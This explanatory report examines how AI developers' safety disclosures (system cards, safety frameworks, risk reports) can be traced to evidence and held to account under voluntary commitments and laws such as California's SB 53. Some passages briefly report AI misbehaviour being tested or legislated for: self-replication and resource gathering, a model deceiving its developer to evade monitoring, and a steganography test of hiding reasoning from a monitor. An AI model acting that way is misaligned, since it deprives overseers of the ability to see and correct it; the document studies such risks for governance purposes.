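# Accountability and traceability in voluntary AI safety disclosures

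## What AI safety disclosures are and what it means to trace one

An AI safety disclosure is any document in which an AI developer tells outsiders about a model's risks, tests or safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, all publish such documents. A typical one accompanies a new model, reports test results on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and concludes that the company may release the model. Customers, journalists, researchers and officials read these disclosures, but few of these readers could repeat the tests.

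Companies began publishing most of these documents voluntarily. Laws now require some of them, so one company may publish a document because it promised to and another because it must. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework" and uses separate documents to address legal duties that differ from it or go further. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while Anthropic's compliance documents use the definition in SB 53, California's AI transparency law, so the term may mean different things in each.

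### The documents

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model release, describing tests, risks and safeguards. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, distinguishes it from a technical report, which mostly covers how engineers built a model and how well it performs, and from a release note, which announces a product. Google DeepMind calls much the same document a "model card", so a report's title doesn't reliably indicate its contents.

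A safety framework is a company policy that sets out how the company will assess severe risks, when it requires safeguards and who decides. The company writes it before the releases it will govern. The framework is built around thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company must take a stated action. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, describes the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" capability in one of them needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

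Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each model launch, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, plus any internal models that the company thinks could pose significant additional risks. Anthropic also promises to explain in these reports whether it believes the benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying its models. This is a different test from safety, because a company can consider a risk real and still decide to take it.

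The model report goes to a regulator. OpenAI calls it a "Safety and Security Model Report" in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote with California's law and the European Union's AI rules in mind. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most capable general-purpose models send this report to the EU's AI Office when they put a model on the market, but they do not have to publish all of it.

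These documents depend on one another. Anthropic says the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 outlines its reasons for releasing the model under the Responsible Scaling Policy. To check whether those reasons satisfy the policy, a reader also needs the version that applied when the model was released. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

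### From model cards to risk reports

The model card is the oldest forerunner of AI safety disclosures. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a one- or two-page record for any trained machine-learning model. They were concerned with bias more than catastrophe. Commercial face-recognition systems had made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and such faults were discovered only after the systems were in use and the people affected spoke up. The card therefore reports test results by group, and by combinations such as age and sex, alongside the model's intended uses and limits. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use the card to pursue remedies, but they also said it should not force a company to reveal proprietary training techniques. Their outline includes the organisation that developed the model but not who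 approved its release.

Meta introduced public system cards in 2022, with Instagram's feed ranking as an early example. Meta reasoned that a product contains many models, along with ranking procedures and design choices that no single model's card describes. Gursoy and Kakadiaris used the same term for a stricter kind of document, a scorecard produced by a formal audit of an AI system in public policy. Developers of large language models use the term for documents they write themselves. In the 2023 GPT-4 system card, OpenAI reported that more than fifty experts had helped test the model, and warned that the card's examples were selective and many of its evaluations incomplete.

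A card of this kind reports what a company found but doesn't commit the company to act on it. Responsible scaling policies were meant to add that commitment. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described such policies as commitments to apply stricter protections to more powerful models. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could release a model that was far enough below the capability thresholds. It could also release a model that had passed a threshold, provided that it had put stricter safeguards in place and assessed the model again.

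This pattern became an international template at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments agreed to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and specify what they would do if a threshold was reached. They also agreed to maintain accountability structures and publish how they carried out these commitments. The commitments left open what each threshold would mean in practice.

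Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Since version 3.0, released in February 2026, the policy has separated the plans Anthropic expects to carry out alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Version 3.0 also introduced risk reports, and a sceptic could fairly say that Anthropic traded firm limits for fuller reporting. The reporting now matters more, because the policy relies less on fixed safety levels and more on written arguments that the risk is low, and outsiders can check little beyond those arguments.

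### Accountability needs someone who can ask

In everyday speech, an accountable company is one that behaves responsibly. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which someone can call an actor to account. A reader can check for the mechanism without judging anyone's character.

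Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist, and the consequences range from fines to a damaged reputation. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and this possibility separates being held to account from a "non-committal provision of information".

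Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but his definition of accountability applies fairly easily to AI companies, and a purely voluntary system card meets little of it. The company is an actor, and the card is an explanation of sorts. But the card is addressed to the public in general, while Bovens wants an account directed at a specific forum. No reader has a right to a reply. The company was free to publish less, and it may face no consequences for a card with little detail beyond some bad press.

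Bovens does not rule out voluntary accounts. An obligation can be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, and bad press counts as a consequence. He classes the accounts that organisations give to the public out of moral duty as "horizontal" accountability. Whether they amount to the full mechanism is, for him, an empirical question, since judgement and sanctions are often lacking. For AI companies, too, this has to be settled case by case, by asking which body can question the company about a particular document and what that body can do if the answers are poor. A board committee, an outside reviewer and a regulator might all qualify, with very different powers.

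A forum also has to know whom to question. Decisions in large organisations pass through so many people and committees that outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands. In a model release, the forum needs to identify the responsible actor, which is the named person or body with authority to accept the remaining risk or stop the release.

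Publishing a lot does not guarantee any of this. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) challenges the assumption that people who can see a system can therefore govern it, and lists ten limits to that ideal. Several apply directly to safety documents. Exposure has little effect on an organisation that can tolerate embarrassment. It also leaves individuals to find, interpret and compare what companies publish. Important information can get lost in the volume, sometimes by design, as when an organisation answers a records request with hundreds of reams of paper. *Transparent to whom*, an article on the same problem, concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience.

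Openness is still a prerequisite for accountability, as Bovens says, because a forum without information has nothing to ask about. But companies do not publish everything, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential. They therefore want independent auditors to have access to those details. They write that public information rarely includes precise test conditions, and usually does not show whether the conclusions generalise or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

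### Traceability

Traceability lets a reader follow a claim back to its evidence, its reasoning and the people who made the decision. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) collects engineering definitions for each of these parts. The definition in an international software standard covers the relationship between a thing and its predecessor, such as a test and the requirement it checks. Another, from a technical report on managing software versions, covers how far each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". The definition from NIST, the US standards agency, covers the ability to trace security-relevant actions to the entity responsible for them.

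Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) brings these ideas together for computing systems. Kroll argues that tracing a system means establishing both how it worked and how and why people created it, in a way that explains its behavior. A complete log of a program's operations would not be enough if it left out the decisions behind the design. Kroll treats traceability as a way to achieve accountability and uses it to work out when transparency helps. This partly answers Ananny and Crawford, since it suggests that the disclosures worth having are those that connect a result to a decision.

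Accountability and traceability depend on each other. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), accountability requires identifiable actors, ways to question them and possible consequences, and all of these need records that make actions and justifications traceable. *From Traceability to Justifiability* argues that even a flawless record doesn't establish whether the recorded reason was a good one.

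### One sentence, eight links

Tracing a safety disclosure means following a chain of eight links: claim, evidence, threshold, safeguard, residual risk, decision, responsible actor and public wording. Companies describe their own work in a similar order. According to Samadi, the process in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework runs from early-warning tests to an assessment of the inherent risk, then to mitigation, an assessment of the residual risk (what remains with the safeguards in place) and a decision on whether to accept it. The company writes the public text near the end, so the reader starts with that text and works backwards.

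Suppose a company publishes this invented sentence: "The model was found safe to deploy."

| Link | What it is | What the reader has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the company asserts | Safe against which harms, and for which users? |
| Evidence | Test results, expert probing, records of a process | Which tests, on which version of the model, with or without safeguards switched on? |
| Threshold | The level that triggers a stated action | Which line did the company compare the results with, and did it draw the line before seeing them? |
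| Safeguard | A measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a filter, an access limit or security for the model's weights (the files that hold the trained model) | Does the claim depend on safeguards, and how did they hold up under attack? |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains with safeguards in place | What could still go wrong, how badly and how probably? |
| Decision | The choice to release, restrict, delay or stop | What did the company approve, on what date and on what conditions? |
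| Responsible actor | The person or body with authority to accept the risk or stop the release | Who did the finding, and could they have said no? |
| Public wording | The text outsiders read | Does "safe" stand in for something weaker in the company's own files? |

The safeguard row matters a great deal because "safe to deploy" can mean either that a model is too weak to do serious harm, or that it is strong enough to do so but the company trusts its protections. Anthropic used both grounds for release in 2025. A single system card covered Claude Sonnet 4, released under ASL-2 safeguards, and Claude Opus 4, released under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The invented sentence would fit both models, but for Opus 4 it depends much more on the protections, so a reader would want to see tests of those protections as well as tests of the model. OpenAI's risk scores for GPT-4o raise a related difficulty.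 They ranged from low to medium, but OpenAI assigned them after mitigation, so even a "low" score describes the model and its safeguards together.

The word "found" in the invented sentence is also ambiguous. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and may accept that risk. "Found" could refer to the group's assessment or to the leadership's acceptance of the risk.

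A traceable version would have to be longer. In this invented example, every clause contains something a reader could dispute: "On 4 May our chief executive approved version 2 for paying customers. Without filters, it exceeded our biology threshold. With filters, outside testers still got dangerous answers in 3 of 500 attempts. We judge the remaining risk low, though a skilled team might succeed more often."

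### Three questions that get confused

The longer version is also more alarming than the short one, although both could describe the same model. Whether the model is safe, whether the evidence is good and whether the document lets a reader judge either are separate questions. For example, a company may have excellent evidence but publish a vague page, or write a candid, well-organised card about a model it should have withheld.

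OpenAI admitted that many of its GPT-4 evaluations were incomplete, which weakens the evidence but makes the document a better disclosure. The same is true of how it reported a test by ARC, an outside organisation, of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 probably could not do so in the setting ARC tried, and left the broader question open. In February 2026, Anthropic made a similar disclosure. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling out such thresholds was getting harder and could take more subjective judgement than it would like. Readers can therefore see that the verdict is less certain than a bare "below threshold" would suggest.

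Tracing directly answers the question about the document. It helps answer the question about the evidence when the company has described its tests in enough detail, but it seldom settles whether the model is safe. A missing link shows that the published case is incomplete, but the model may still be harmless. It is probably easier to make the opposite mistake and assume the model is safe because the document is long and frank, since readers who come to trust the authors may extend that trust to the model.

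## Establishing what a company must publish and what it may keep back

A review of a safety disclosure starts with a list of the documents that should exist. A reader who opens the system card first can judge only what the company chose to publish, and may not notice that another report is missing. For each document, the list should give the rule that calls for it, the version of that rule in force on the release date, and the intended recipient, since some documents go to the public and others only to a government.

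What a company must publish depends on its revenue, how much computing power it used to train the model, whether outsiders can use the model, and where the company offers it. California law requires a large American company that launches a new flagship model in December 2026 to publish a framework and a report timed to the launch. The company may also have promised to publish other documents, and these promises vary a good deal between companies.

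### What the companies promised

The Seoul commitments of 2024 had sixteen original signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, gives the full text. The signatories' one deadline was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. They also promised to report publicly on their progress, except for details that "would increase risk" or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. Each company decides for itself when that exception applies, but it should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors" such as its home government, "as appropriate".

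The commitments contain no later schedule, no template and no penalty. They call for a framework and some account of how the company has followed it, but a short web page might be enough for the account.

For the France summit, OpenAI (2025) published an update on its voluntary commitments. The company was still scoring risk after mitigation, as it had for GPT-4o, and could continue developing a model only if that score was "high" or below. Two months later, version 2 of its framework dropped the "low" and "medium" levels and defined "High" as a level of capability. The word can therefore refer to risk after mitigation in a system card from March 2025 and to capability in one from May 2025.

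In that second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to publish, for all "major deployments", the scope of its testing, the capability results in every field it tracks, its reasons for deploying, and anything else that was decisive. If the model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI adds information about safeguards. It may redact or summarise the results and safeguards "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". The framework also requires OpenAI to test some agents that only its own staff will use, but the publication clause doesn't clearly cover them.

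If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It promises to acknowledge any such change publicly and to share information showing that its protections are still stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI sometimes publishes earlier than the framework requires. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before.

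Anthropic publishes its main reports on a schedule, and two events require it to publish an analysis between them. The first is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The second is a determination that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than earlier models did, in which case Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days. This second requirement is a stronger promise than OpenAI's because it covers models that customers cannot buy. But the 30 days start when Anthropic makes the determination, and outsiders cannot see when that happens.

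In each risk report, Anthropic also promises to describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report, decisions to use a new model internally between reports, and missed goals in its safety roadmap. A reader with two consecutive reports can check whether the second accounts for what changed. Anthropic may redact for reasons that "include but are not limited to" legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, but it promises to disclose that each redaction exists. Roughly once a year, the company also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but it does not promise to publish that review.

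The disclosure promises in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are much weaker. If a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, its main thresholds, and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities. This information may include test designs, results and plans for safeguards. The commitment does not cover a model that has crossed the threshold if the company considers its safeguards adequate. The disclosure section promises the public nothing, although Google DeepMind does publish model cards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, welcomes its new lower thresholds and stricter security but finds the governance section thin and external accountability limited.

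### California's SB 53

California has made some AI safety disclosures compulsory through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

The law applies to a "frontier developer", which is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other modifications. Most of the heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These duties apply to every company above both thresholds, including Meta and xAI, regardless of what the company promises in its own framework.

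A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- national and international standards
- thresholds for catastrophic risk
- safeguards
- the review of both before release or extensive internal use
- outside assessment
- updates to the framework
- security for unreleased model weights
- safety incidents
- internal governance
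- risks from the company's own use of its models

The legislature did not say where a threshold should lie or which safeguards are good enough. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new text with a justification. The reader's list should therefore also include old versions and justifications.

The second public document is the transparency report, due before or when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer below the revenue line could meet these requirements without reporting any safety tests. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the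 extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may publish all of this in a system card. Because California requires only summaries, a system card with detailed test results usually exceeds the legal requirement.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Risks from information that is already public in much the same form do not count. A company that says nothing about bias or users' mental health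 has not broken this law.

#### What only the state receives

The transparency report covers models that the company makes available to others, unless outsiders get access mainly to help develop or evaluate them. For models in internal use, a large developer sends summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

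Incident reports go to the same office. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All but one kind of incident must involve actual harm: theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury, loss of control that does the same, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly report with anonymised totals, so the public will learn roughly how many incidents there were but probably not which developers had them.

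In August 2026, OpenAI proposed that California extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. A model can do that without injuring anyone, so the present definition would usually not cover it.

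#### Redactions, false statements and whistleblowers

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published version. These rules are stricter than OpenAI's voluntary clause, which allows the company to summarise without marking what it left out.

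SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage that risk. The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so it can apply to a blog post or a voluntary risk report. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they comply with their framework. Statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

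Employees who see the unredacted version may be the state's best source of information. The whistleblower rules protect staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable colleague if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the transparency law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Employees without these risk duties have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

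A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers. For any large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

### New York and Illinois

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments bring the act close to California's law. As given in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the act's list of basic contents for a transparency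 report matches California's almost word for word. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendments also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company's first violation can now cost it up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. A repeat offender could therefore pay more in New York than in California. New York's Department of Financial Services can also write detailed rules under the act, so the state may eventually require more than the statute's wording suggests.

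In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives start dates of 1 January 2027 for the disclosure and whistleblower duties and 1 January 2028 for the framework and the audits. Illinois will also require incident reports and confidential channels for employees, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

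An early version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported, but the legislature passed the law without them. California legislators have since proposed a framework for independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, which Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* lists among the bills that OpenAI supports.

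A reader checking a model released in 2026 needs only the California statute, because the other two were not yet in force. The three will overlap from 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine regards them as a de facto national standard because developers of the most advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

### The European Union, Washington and the OECD

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they meet them. The code treats the safety framework much like the model report, with the full text going to the AI Office and a shorter version to the public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's complete framework under California's SB 53 but only the public summary of its framework under the EU code. The AI Office can therefore hold a longer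 version than the one published. If a sentence in the public text looks vague, outside readers cannot tell whether the longer version contains the missing detail.

Definitions also differ between jurisdictions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on the broad outlines of regulation but continuing disagreement about key definitions and scope. OpenAI's governance framework uses "systemic risk" to cover both the European term and California's "catastrophic risk". The combined term includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out. A reader looking for manipulation tests in a system card therefore needs to know which of the two frameworks OpenAI is applying.

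In 2026 the US government introduced its own framework for testing frontier models, and it has declined to release the terms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a company must hand over under the framework or whether it has done so. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body. If such a contract is secret, a gap in a California filing could have a lawful explanation that outsiders cannot check.

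The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. Developers submit written accounts of how they manage risk. In a submission in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before release, and refers readers to the GPT-4o system card for details. Because the submission relies on the card, a claim that appears in both is only one piece of evidence.

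### When breaking a promise becomes illegal

SB 53 penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", which makes the company's voluntary promises legally enforceable. The state requires the company to have a framework, the company decides what the framework contains, and the Attorney General can sue the company for departing from it.

Only the framework that the company adopts for this purpose has that effect. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 document. Its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026) and covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also keeps its SB 53 duties in a separate document. If either company broke a promise made only in its voluntary policy, that alone would not violate its statutory framework. The company might still have misled the public about how it manages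 catastrophic risk, which is a different violation and harder to prove.

The commitments in OpenAI's legal framework differ in how easily they could be enforced. OpenAI writes that it will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it also decides what is acceptable, using "holistic judgment" and whatever safety margins it considers appropriate. A prosecutor would struggle to show that it had judged wrongly. OpenAI also writes that it documents why the risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This commitment is much easier to enforce because a prosecutor can check whether the document exists.

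Supporters consider the arrangement a clear improvement on promises alone. Transformer welcomed a bill that would require companies to follow their safety policies instead of relying on voluntary commitments "that some seem to ignore". The arrangement also suits a field in which companies hold most of the technical knowledge. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the logic of SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check their claims.

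Critics complain that compliance checks are weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) accepts that the law binds companies to their commitments, but objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Illinois audits partly address this but, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes, the auditors will test each company against its own standards, so a company with undemanding standards should find the audit easier to pass.

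The other complaint is that the law may reward vagueness. A company can break a promise like "We will not release a model that scores above 20 percent on this test," but it can hardly break "We will take appropriate measures in light of the evidence." Both describe an approach to thresholds, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the second. The timing of Anthropic's policy change is weak evidence of this effect. Its older policy included a commitment to pause development, as GovAI describes, and version 3.0 replaced that policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But Anthropic gave a different reason for the change, and its legal commitments are in a separate document.

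There are some limits on how vague a framework can be. A company must address all ten subjects and publicly justify any material change, so it cannot quietly remove a firm limit. Customers, employees and other governments may also notice vague language. These pressures probably do more to make companies specific about procedures than about the level of risk they will accept, which the law lets them choose. Much depends on how the state applies the statute. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as implementation begins. If officials accept general statements, companies will have little reason to write anything more precise.

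### Missing and late documents

The simplest failure is not publishing an item on the list. Two examples come from 2025, before the law applied. *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*, a 2025 news story, reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, months before publishing a safety report for it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and decided not to publish a safety report. Outside researchers later found signs that GPT-4.1 might be less aligned than earlier models, a result readers would have wanted to compare with OpenAI's own tests.

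Neither omission broke a statute, because SB 53 was still a bill. The legislature evidently had such gaps in mind when it wrote in the act that major developers had made it industry practice to publish frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

SB 53 requires a report for any new model above 10^26 operations, even if the company sells a stronger one, so a company cannot avoid reporting by arguing that the model is not at the frontier. Calling a release a preview or an experiment does not change this if the model is available to third parties for a purpose that is not primarily its development or evaluation. A preview that paying customers use for ordinary work would seem to qualify. The report is due by launch, so one published a month later is late regardless of its quality.

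Two difficulties remain in establishing that a document is missing. First, companies do not have to publish how much computing power they used, so an outsider may be unable to show that a model exceeds the computing threshold. The legislature seems to have foreseen this, because it told California's Department of Technology to consider "external verifiability" when recommending new definitions. Second, a company must publish a new report for an update only if the model is "substantially modified", and it decides this using criteria in its own framework. A reader who finds no report for an update should check the framework first, and then check whether the company applied its test the same way to earlier updates.

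Outsiders can't run this check on the confidential filings. If a company failed to send California a summary of its internal-use risks, or sent the AI Office a model report with little detail, the public record would look the same as if it had complied.

### The rules side by side

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Audience | Content | Permitted omissions | Penalty or check |
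|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Public, with more detail for home governments and other trusted actors | A safety framework and an account of how the company follows it | Details that would raise risk or disproportionately reveal commercial secrets | None |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Public | Tests, results and reasons for major deployments, with safeguards for models beyond High | Redaction or summary "where necessary" | None in the framework |
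| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Public, with unredacted reports for at least 200 employees | Risk reports every three to six months and analyses of some models in between | Legal, commercial, safety, privacy and other reasons, with each redaction disclosed | Outside review of procedure about once a year |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | Government authorities | Information about a model that poses unmitigated, material risk | Proprietary and sensitive information | None in the framework |
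| SB 53, public documents | Public | Framework, justified changes and a transparency report for each new model | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal duties, with a description and justification | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| SB 53, confidential documents | California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of internal-use risk and incident reports | Full assessments of internal use, since a summary is enough | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
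| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Public and state authorities | Much the same as California | Close to California's | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in stages from January 2027 | Public, state authorities and auditors | Disclosures and incident reports, with a framework from 2028 | Based largely on the California and New York laws | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
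| EU code of practice | AI Office, with a summary for the public | Safety framework and model report | The public version can be much shorter | Fines under the AI Act |
| US federal testing framework | Federal government | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| OECD framework for the Hiroshima Process | Public | Written account of risk management | The company chooses whether to take part | None |

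## Following a safety claim back to its evidence

Once a reader has the right document, the next step is to pick one claim and find the evidence for it. A single sentence may contain several claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that the company's new model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry, but stays below High in AI self-improvement. Each conclusion rests on different tests, so convincing evidence about cybersecurity does not support the conclusion about biology.

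The reader then has to establish which version of the model the claim covers, and in what setting. Companies test several versions under one name. OpenAI ran some of Astra's biology tests on a model that often refuses dangerous questions, and others on a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested pre-release snapshots of Astra with OpenAI's production filters switched off. Any of these might score differently from the product customers use. The documents also change, so it helps to note the date of the copy. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September 2026, and one revision corrected health scores from a misconfigured test.

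A safety claim and the test behind it may be in different documents. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind spread its case for Gemini 3 Pro over three documents. The short model card gives the conclusion that the model reached no critical capability level. The definitions and reasons are in a separate report, and a reader needs a methodology supplement to learn that some scores for rival models came from those models' developers.

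After finding the test, the reader should check whether it could have contradicted the claim. If a company claims that a model lacks an ability, a model with that ability should score visibly higher on the test. Failing an easy test is good evidence that the ability is missing, but failing a very hard one is much weaker evidence, since a dangerous model might fail it too.

In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to solve maths problems secretly while working on a coding task. It solved them, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions always detected this. OpenAI took the result as a sign that Astra can't do steganography (hiding complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text). The test has some value as evidence because it could have contradicted that claim, but it covered only one kind of hidden task. A LessWrong commentary, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what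 comes next*, lists the steganography claim among several in OpenAI's system card that seem unjustified.

### What a full report of a test contains

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned questions like these into a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. They revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, but no single test has to meet them all because some are alternatives. A developer earns half a point for supplying a stated minimum and a full point for supplying the rest as well.

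The information must be in the model report itself. If a benchmark's original paper gives human scores, the developer gets no credit unless its report repeats them. The developer may leave out hazardous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them.

STREAM measures only the reporting, so even a bad test can earn full marks if the developer describes it fully.

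Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. At least one report contained some or all of the required information for 16 of the 23 criteria, and none contained any for the other seven. Two analysts marked most of the tests separately, settled their differences in meetings and sent the results to the companies for comment. The researchers still expect reasonable people to disagree with some of the marks. Their examples are more useful than the totals because they show how a missing detail can mislead a reader.

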